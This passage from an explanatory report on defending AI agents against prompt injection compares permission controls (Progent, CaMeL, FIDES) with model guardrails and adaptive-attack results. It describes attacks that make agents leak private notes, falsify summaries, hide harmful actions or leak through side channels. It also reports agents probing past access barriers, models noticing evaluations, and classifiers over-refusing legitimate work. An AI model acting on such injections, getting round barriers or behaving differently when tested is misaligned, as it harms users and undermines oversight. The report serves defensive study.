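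Progent is not designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that steers an agent towards one of several legitimate products. Nor is it designed to stop attacks that only change what the agent writes, so it can't prevent the *false summary*. When Progent runs as a proxy, it can't control the agent's built-in tools if their calls don't pass through the proxy.

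### Planning before reading

Progent checks calls that a model proposes after reading the hostile email. Another approach is to finalize the calls before any model reads the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that use this idea or a similar one. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models probably can't offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

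| Pattern | How it might handle Nadia's request | What the hidden text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions, such as displaying the email or sending a standard acknowledgement, and never sees the results | None of the assistant's actions, but the assistant can't write a summary |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of calls before it reads the email | The summary and the wording of the reply |
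| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it mentions a delay | The answer about that email |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing the email, and another reads it but has no tools | The summary and the wording of the reply |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The summary and the wording of the reply |
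| Context minimisation | The software turns Nadia's request into a query, then removes the request from the model's input | The summary and the wording of the reply, since this pattern guards against hostile text in the request |

Map-reduce suits requests that cover many documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result by submitting an invoice.

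The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, handles Nadia's request more fully. A privileged model plans the work. It can fetch Alice's email, but the software stores it under a name such as `$EMAIL` and shows the model only the name. The privileged model then calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise `$EMAIL` and draft a reply. The software stores these results under names as well, and fills in the text only when it sends the reply or shows Nadia the summary.

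*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models this pattern mathematically. In that model, an injection cannot add a tool call to a fixed plan. It can only make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. This guarantee assumes that the request is clean and that the planning model never reads the untrusted text.

A wrong answer from the quarantined model can still leak data. In one of the paper's examples, the injection makes that model quote private notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. This *leaking reply* requires no extra call. The *outside email* could also still happen in another form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a plan in which the quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text, and the privileged model uses it as the recipient without seeing it. If Nadia asked the assistant to reply to the address in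 Alice's signature, the hidden text could supply a different one.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

CaMeL adds rules about the data that moves through the plan. Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, presented it with nine colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A trusted model turns Nadia's request into a program, which might look like this:

```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="Alice")
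notes   = read_notes(project="Harbour")
summary = reader("Summarise this email", email)
reply   = reader("Draft a reply", email, notes)
send_email(to="Alice", body=reply)
show_user(summary)
```

Here `reader` is the quarantined model. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the code line by line and tags each value with its sources and the people who are allowed to read it. The reply comes from both the email and the notes, so it inherits the restrictions on both. Before the interpreter sends the reply, it checks a policy that is also written as code. The policy might require that the recipient came from Nadia's request and is allowed to read everything in the body.

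Alice isn't allowed to read the notes, so the interpreter blocks the reply that would leak them. It would also block a harmless reply based on the notes, because the tags record only where text came from, not what it reveals. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL asks the user to approve the action in such cases.

The guarantee is that hidden text cannot change the program, and that no value can reach a tool if its tags violate that tool's policy. This holds only if Nadia's request is clean, the tags and policies are right, and the interpreter works correctly.

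Policies that have to serve every task are hard to get right. Xiang and colleagues discuss CaMeL's rule for a payment tool, which roughly requires that the recipient's details come only from the user and that the recipient be allowed to see all the payment details. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the account details come from the bill. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a certain shop, the agent may look up the price online. A planted page could then raise the amount, and the rule would allow the payment because the recipient is still Joe.

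Tags can also miss information that leaks through the agent's behaviour. Suppose the program opens a public web page only if `reader` answers that the reply is urgent. Hidden text could make `reader` answer "urgent" only if Nadia's highest price is above €50,000. The request for the page contains no private data, but anyone who can see whether it arrives learns something about the price. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses a plan of this kind and concludes that tags are not enough for every plan if they follow data but not control flow (the choice of which steps to run).

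CaMeL's developers found such side channels in their own system. Narisetty and colleagues report that the developers demonstrated one leak through indirect dependencies and another in which the attacker triggers an error. The developers also discuss a timing leak, which their implementation reduces. Each run may reveal only a little, but that can be enough if the secret is a yes-or-no answer. CaMeL also does not try to stop attacks that only alter text, so the *false summary* still reaches Nadia.

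### FIDES: the rule for combining labels

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also tracks data but specifies more explicitly how labels combine. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the dual-LLM pattern, since both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's input.

Each piece of data has one label for integrity and another for confidentiality. In the simplest version, integrity is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is low (L, for public data) or high (H, for secret data). The labels have an order:

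T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H

Data may flow upwards in this order but not downwards. When software combines data with labels ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the result receives their join, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is the lowest label at or above both. The result is therefore untrusted if either input is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U) and secret if either input is secret (L ⊔ H = H). Labels that combine in this way form a type of lattice.

A company usually needs to know who may read something, not only whether it is secret. The confidentiality label can therefore be a set of permitted readers, and the join keeps only the readers that both sets have in common. If Alice and Nadia may read the email, and Nadia and her colleague Tom may read the notes, then for a reply based on both:

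{Alice, Nadia} ∩ {Nadia, Tom} = {Nadia}

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the integrity policy, a consequential call can run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. Under the confidentiality policy, data can be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The software blocks the reply because Alice is a recipient and only Nadia is permitted to read the data.

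The confidentiality policy limits what an injection can leak, though the injection can still influence the agent. The integrity policy stops untrusted text from triggering consequential calls. In an ordinary agent, however, the integrity policy has the same drawback as Biba's rule, because the agent could no longer send anything once it had read Alice's email.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data only when necessary. If a tool returns something that would raise the label of the planning model's input, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model the variable's name. The planning model can then decide to reply to Alice without having read her email. The company can relax the integrity policy for the body of a message, while still requiring the recipient and the decision to send to be trusted. This lets the hidden text influence the wording, but if the body must be trusted, the assistant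 can't send a reply based on Alice's email.

Sometimes the planning model needs some information about the hidden data. Suppose Nadia says, "If Alice asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." FIDES can use the quarantined model to check whether the email contains a meeting request, and restrict its output to yes or no. A company may decide that one bit of untrusted information is safe enough to give the planning model. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the details in another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could still get a false meeting added to the calendar, but could not use the yes-or-no answer to give the planning model new instructions.

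For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the stored data, and write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if their public parts are identical. Let g be the change that a particular sequence of steps makes to the data. For every sequence that the agent can carry out, explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

The definition means that if the agent takes the same steps, changing only the secret data changes nothing an outsider can see. It doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from which steps the agent takes, or from timing and the size of network messages. So FIDES, too, could leak the price range through the visit to a public page. A stricter property would cover the choice of steps, but Costa and colleagues consider it impractical because it would in effect forbid any tool that might change public data once the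 agent had used one that might read a secret.

Enforcement depends on the initial labels being correct. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but accept that someone may have shared it more widely. They also say that a company might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. If the classifier missed an injection, the attacker's text could then authorise actions. Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail at assigning labels, and report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

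The main FIDES experiment did not test this problem. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels relied on knowledge of the attacks that no company would have. The policies stopped every attack in the benchmark, which is good evidence that enforcement works when the labels are right.

Correct labels don't guarantee sensible decisions. In one banking task, the user wanted the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent read the transactions' dates and amounts, which were labeled trusted, but not the untrusted description, and changed the password because one amount was high. The policies allowed this because they check where information came from, not whether the agent had enough of it.

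### Do real tasks need a new plan?

A fixed plan works for Nadia's original request, because the assistant reads, summarises and replies whatever Alice wrote. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent, and call a task data-dependent if the right tool calls depend on what the agent finds. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as data-dependent, which is 20 of the 97 tasks overall. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks most of these by design.

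Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue in their March 2026 position paper that strict isolation fails too often in realistic work. In one example, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has moved to a different address from the one in the agent's plan. If the agent can't change its plan, it can only repeat the failed call. In another example, a programmer asks an agent to repair failing tests. Each repair changes what fails next, so nobody can list the steps in advance.

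A plan can include branches for foreseeable problems, as FIDES does with the meeting request. Xiang and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every error, and that an attacker may be able to influence which branch the agent takes. They want information to flow from the model that handles outside data back to the planning model. The dual-LLM pattern exists to prevent this flow, so they have to explain how to make it safe.

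They would use ordinary code wherever a rule is enough, and a learned model for decisions that depend on meaning, such as whether a new data source serves the user's purpose. They would restrict what information the model receives and what it may decide. If Alice asked when the site would be ready, the model might receive Nadia's request and a short entry proposing that the assistant also read the project schedule, but not the email.

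An entry proposing to send every contract to a stranger would look wrong to such a judge, but a careful attacker would ask for something closer to the task, such as the project's price list. The structured format makes it harder for the attacker to give the judge instructions, but the attacker may still influence what the entry proposes.

Xiang and colleagues also suggest having the agent's model repeat each instruction before following it, so that software can search for the wording in the trusted and untrusted parts of the input. If an instruction came from Alice's email, the software could block it or ask Nadia. They also suggest having a model write a small checking program for each step. When an agent looks up a company's revenue, for example, the program might accept only a number from the correct table cell.

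They report no experiments on these proposals, and accept that a complete formal guarantee is impossible when a model is involved in security decisions. They aim to stop easy attacks and make the others harder, and point out that human assistants also fall for phishing emails.

DRIFT, an earlier design, uses models in a similar way. It makes its first plan from the user's request alone. As the agent works, one model judges whether to change the plan and another removes text that may be malicious. Shi and colleagues object that DRIFT has no deterministic check to back up its model-written policies. Xiang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on DRIFT, think an adaptive attacker could still mislead the model that judges plan changes.

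The disagreement is partly about what to build. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want restricted agents for particular jobs, while Xiang and colleagues write about general-purpose agents with full autonomy. The case for strict isolation is stronger for office work like Nadia's than for programming, which supplies several of the examples against it. If Alice asks about the site, FIDES could let the planning model learn which of a few listed topics her question concerns and then fetch the matching file. The attacker could choose the wrong topic but couldn't add one to the list. This works only for needs that someone foresaw. AgentDojo can't show how common unforeseen needs are, because so few of its tasks require a new plan partway through.

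### Decisions left to people

Some requests are unclear even without an attacker. If Nadia asks for a summary of her urgent emails, "urgent" might mean that a message mentions a deadline within 24 hours or that it carries a particular label. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model would need her to clarify. In other cases, an action fits the task but may still be unacceptable. A bug report might include a command that reproduces the bug but also runs an attacker's code. Programmers also make the mistake of running such commands when they follow repair instructions they find online.

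People also have to step in when untrusted text should legitimately cause an action, as with a meeting request. Narisetty and colleagues say nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks software can secure. CaMeL asks for the user's approval, which again relies on people who may be tired or deceived.

Good design can reduce the number of approval requests. In Progent's AgentDojo experiments, only 6% of policy updates added permissions and so needed approval. When a person reviewed the initial policy and all these additions, no attack succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never let the agent send money without restricting the recipient. The result is weak evidence of how well the system would work with a busy employee who wants the task finished.

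Xiang and colleagues suggest asking more questions at the start of a task, to avoid interruptions later, and learning a user's preferences over time, as a new human assistant would. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that tracing where data came from could also make approval quicker and more reliable. For example, before the assistant replies to Alice, CaMeL could use its tags to warn Nadia that the draft uses her private notes. It could not show her which sentence uses them, because the quarantined model read the notes and the email together and the tags apply to the whole draft.

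## Tests of model-level guardrails

None of these enforced limits stops the *false summary* or makes the model ignore the hidden text in Alice's email. To do either, a company has to rely on a learned model, either the assistant itself or a second model that screens what the assistant reads. Test results for these guardrails range from nearly perfect to nearly useless, mostly because only some tests use attackers who adapt and try again.

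### How the guardrails work

The simplest guardrails change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. Neither method requires training, but both work only to the extent that the model responds to these cues.

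Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt outranks the user, and both outrank tool results. The training examples include conflicts, where the model should ignore the lower-ranking instruction, and cases where that instruction is harmless and the model should follow it.

StruQ, a method from 2024, uses ordinary software to put the request and the data in separate fields of a fixed format, marked by reserved tokens. The software deletes those tokens from the data so that an outsider can't forge a boundary. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer doesn't follow it. The software can guarantee that the boundary is genuine, but only the training makes the model ignore instructions in the data.

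SecAlign trains on pairs of answers. Let x be an input that contains a user's request, some data and an instruction hidden in the data. Let y⁺ be an answer to the request and y⁻ an answer to the hidden instruction. For either answer y, define

r(y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives it. If training has made an answer more likely, r(y) is positive. SecAlign adjusts the model to reduce the average of

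loss = −log σ( β [ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a positive constant that the developers choose. With β = 1, the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, because the two models are still identical. If training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

StruQ trains a model only to give the right answer, while SecAlign also makes the wrong answer less likely. However, no finite amount of training reduces the wrong answer's probability to zero, and the training examples include only some kinds of hidden instruction. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B trained with SecAlign. It was trained on template-based attacks in tasks without tool calls, so its resistance has to generalize to protect agents or to stop other kinds of attack.

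A newer approach trains the model against an attacker that keeps learning. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in the company's other models. OpenAI then uses the attacks to train those models.

Detectors are separate models that flag attacks in incoming text and sometimes in the agent's output. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary detector. Setting a stricter threshold for blocking text catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent email. PIGuard's training is designed to reduce these false alarms.

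A sanitising model such as DataFilter removes only the suspicious part, so Nadia would still get a summary of what Alice wrote. But the filter also has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can try to mislead it.

Two further defences run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the incoming text probably caused them, rather than the user's request.

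### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve such defences. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations, and they used four kinds of attack:

- *gradient-based*: software uses the model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would help, which requires the model's weights;
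- *reinforcement learning*: an attacking model tries a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds in each of 32 sessions per case, while training updates it to favour what worked;
- *search*: a strong model rewrites the most promising attempts so far, for up to 800 attempts per case;
- *people*: more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how efficiently. The reinforcement-learning attacker also received a description of the defence from the paper that proposed it. Against detectors, the search attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

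To test agents' defences against indirect prompt injection, they used 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and workspace settings. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard attack. The search attack counts as successful on a case if any of its attempts achieves the attacker's goal.

| Defence | Clean utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
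|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

Testing with only the static attack would have made PIGuard and MELON look perfect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search attack got past both. The static attack also never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. PIGuard was the most effective defence overall, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Making the detector less strict would probably recover some of those tasks, but it would then presumably catch fewer attacks.

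Defences based on training did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of cases. Adding PIGuard reduced this to 64%, the lowest rate for any pairing with Meta-SecAlign, but utility fell from 73% to 38%. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case. It also evaded Data Sentinel every time and made the protected model carry out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

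Hiding MELON from the search attacker helped a little, lowering the attack's success rate on Llama 3.3 70B from 95% with full knowledge of the defence to 76% with none. Many of the successful injections against detectors did not look harmful or openly contradict the user, so a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging more harmless text.

The human participants broke every scenario they were given, even though nobody told them which defences were running. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%. The comparison favours the people as a group, because often hundreds of them tried a scenario, while the search attack had only one run.

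An outsider who emails Nadia's assistant would usually have fewer advantages than these attackers, because the outsider would not see a confidence score and dozens of strange emails from one supplier might attract attention. But the successful search attacks needed a median of only 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defence, and an attacker could practise on a rented copy of the model before emailing Nadia. The results are a good reason to distrust low scores from static tests, though they don't measure how likely a particular company is to suffer a successful attack.

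Nasr and colleagues warn that their results can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differ from one defence to another. The results also don't show whether guardrails can hold against an attacker with limited means. The researchers recommend detectors as a useful part of a wider defence, since detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

Nasr and colleagues did not test any deterministic controls. They left out CaMeL, the tool filter and another system that plans before reading, because in most of their scenarios the planted text could not have changed the plan and the attack was bound to fail. This argument is sound for those scenarios, but they did not test it. They also say that such systems suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility, and they suggest testing them on tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads.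 Five of the fourteen researchers also worked on CaMeL, which is another reason for someone else to run that test. A fair comparison would use the same attacker against both kinds of control, as *AutoDojo* does.

### A public competition

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defences added to models from 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger competition that tested the models' own resistance. The security company Gray Swan ran it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

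In each scenario, the attacker controlled part of one source that the agent read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. The attacker could see the whole conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action to cause, and saw the agent's response before trying again. The agent had one turn to respond but could make several tool calls in it. Real attackers rarely see so much, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though an attacker with several turns might do better.

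In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a model judged the answer. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent did so but told the user, the attack would fail.

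The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in roughly 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in 1–3%. For an *injected action*, the higher figures are often the relevant ones, because a payment to the wrong account costs the company money whether or not the assistant mentions it afterwards.

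Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8% of attempts) than against agents that used a computer through its screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). The order varied by model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when using a computer, at 16.2%. More capable models were not reliably safer, since the correlation between capability and attack success rate was weak and could easily have been due to chance. Within the Claude family, however, larger models resisted attacks better. The researchers conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

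One group of near-identical attack texts, all from a single participant, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Texts that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against each of the others. None of the texts that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do better to develop attacks on a strong model. The researchers see this as a reason to add system-level defences, although they tested none.

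### One attempt and many

How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on how the failures are spread across scenarios. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed across a test's 100 scenarios. If the agent has a 1% chance of failing in each scenario, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at each would succeed in about 63 of the scenarios. If the agent always fails in one scenario and never in the other 99, repeated attempts would not help the attacker.

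In general, let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario i, and let p be the average of these chances. If attempts within a scenario are independent, the average chance of at least one success in k attempts is

S(k) = average of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The two sides are equal for k > 1 only if every scenario is equally hard. The more the scenarios differ in difficulty, the further S(k) falls below the right-hand side.

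The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the Claude Opus 4.5 figures quoted earlier to a Gray Swan benchmark, while Narisetty and colleagues cite them for coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, which is a slower rise than if every scenario were equally hard.

Suppose instead that 37% of the scenarios never fall, and that an attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in each of the other 63%. The formula then gives

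S(1) = 0.63 × 0.075 ≈ 4.7%

S(10) = 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) ≈ 34%

S(100) = 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰⁰) ≈ 63%

which fits the reported figures closely. Other mixtures would fit too, and the scenarios that seem never to fall might give way after a thousand attempts. But the fit illustrates how a model can be firm in some situations and quite weak in others, with an average that describes neither. For Nadia's company, the useful question is which group its own tasks belong to.

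Successful attacks were also clustered in the competition. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scored scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 of the scenarios (80%), but they broke only 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, since participants chose which scenarios to spend time on.

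The formula also doesn't account for attackers learning. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The first success might take hundreds of attempts, but the attacker can then send the same text to every employee whose assistant reads outside email. Most attempts are failures by people still experimenting, so a low overall success rate is a poor measure of the danger from a text that already works.

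### Developers' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the results of injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. The results depend heavily on the setting. The table gives figures from three cards, two of which are cited from reporting by VentureBeat, a technology news site. "Safeguards" here means protections the developer adds around the model, such as classifiers.

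| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | coding | 200 | off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | computer use through a graphical interface | 1 | off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | computer use through a graphical interface | 200 | off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | computer use through a graphical interface | 200 | on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | web browsing | 1 | off | 31.5% |
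| Claude Opus 4.8 | web browsing | 1 | on | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | coding, tools and computer use | 15 | on | 8.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted attacks well in the coding test, but when it worked through a graphical interface, most attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded, even with safeguards on.

Safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in web browsing by a factor of about 60, according to VentureBeat. They look far less effective for Claude Opus 4.6, but the number of attempts may explain much of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. The models and settings also differ, so the two results don't show that the safeguards improved.

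The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) in 129 scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark that draws on the public competitions. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% within 15 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company.

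OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests. In OpenAI's own test, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test with GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red's approach to train the model, so a high score partly shows that the training worked on the attacks it targeted. The 8.5% in the table comes from the second test, Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time.

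Anthropic's card gives 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a Gray Swan benchmark with the same number of attempts. The two companies probably used different attacks or settings, so Claude Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% don't establish that Claude Opus 5 is four times as secure. Comparisons within a single card are more reliable, and in both cards the newer model resists attacks much better than the older one.

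Google's newest models also score well in Gray Swan's own tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The success rate was 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers to keep its documents private may therefore get much weaker protection against injection.

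The best-defended models have improved since 2025, when even the best of them were broken far more often in comparable numbers of attempts. It is less clear how the newer models would hold up against attacks designed specifically for them. The benchmark OpenAI used consists of 1,810 attacks from earlier competitions, so it is a static test whose attacks are not adapted to the model being tested. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat weak models rarely work on strong ones, so a fixed collection will tend to overstate the robustness of each new generation.

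The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the 2025 paper on detection, built *FrontierBreach*, a different set of attacks based on longer office tasks. PromptArmor claims it is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% result contradicts this, and PromptArmor sells security services. Still, the benchmark suggests that new attacks can expose failures in a model with excellent scores.

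The models may also recognise tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Enforced limits such as permission checks don't have this problem, because they give the same result in a test as in real use.

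### What guardrails do that permissions cannot

A permission check establishes whether a user may use a tool, but not what they want it for. A guardrail can refuse a harmful request even from an authorised user. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity work, such as generating exploits, and most biology research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. Anthropic thus uses permissions to decide which users face the stricter guardrails.

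Such refusals can also stop legitimate work. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says it is just as robust. If so, many of the requests blocked earlier were legitimate.

A determined user may also get around a refusal. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, two of which, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content. Their reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers. Users are better placed than outsiders to mount such attacks because they can write to the model directly and read its replies, but a company can log their requests under their names.

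Guardrails can also detect when a permitted action would be harmful in a particular case. OpenAI tested this by giving its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Each task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user. The table shows how often each outcome occurred, in per cent.

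| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

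These are cases of *agent error*, which injection tests leave out. With the older model, written instructions alone prevented about four-fifths of the unauthorised transactions. Better training prevented slightly more without any instructions, and combining the two prevented the most. The policy did not reduce GPT-6 Astra's data leaks, perhaps because the model has to detect that it is about to leak something before it can ask. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

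Training also affects how an agent responds to a barrier such as an "access denied" message. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off controls that would probably have stopped many of these attempts. Still, an agent that keeps looking is more likely to find a gap in its permissions, so a model that stops at barriers makes imperfect permissions safer.

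*Authorised misuse* remains difficult to recognise. If Nadia asks the assistant to send the Harbour files to her private address, a model might detect that the address is outside the company and that the request covers far more than she usually needs. But she could have a good reason, such as a train journey without access to the company's network, or she could invent one. OpenAI's tests of harmful requests include fraud and planning for violence, which are easier to recognise from the request itself. A good score on these tests is weak evidence that a model would stop an employee from quietly taking her project's files to a competitor.

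## Experiments that put both kinds of control under the same attacks

Nasr and colleagues left out enforced limits, but other researchers have tested both kinds of control against the same attacks. In most of these tests, enforced limits let through fewer attacks than guardrails did, but some limits also stopped the agent from finishing much of its ordinary work. A large benchmark from October 2026 found the opposite, though probably in part because of how it adapted and scored the limits.

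### The designers' own figures

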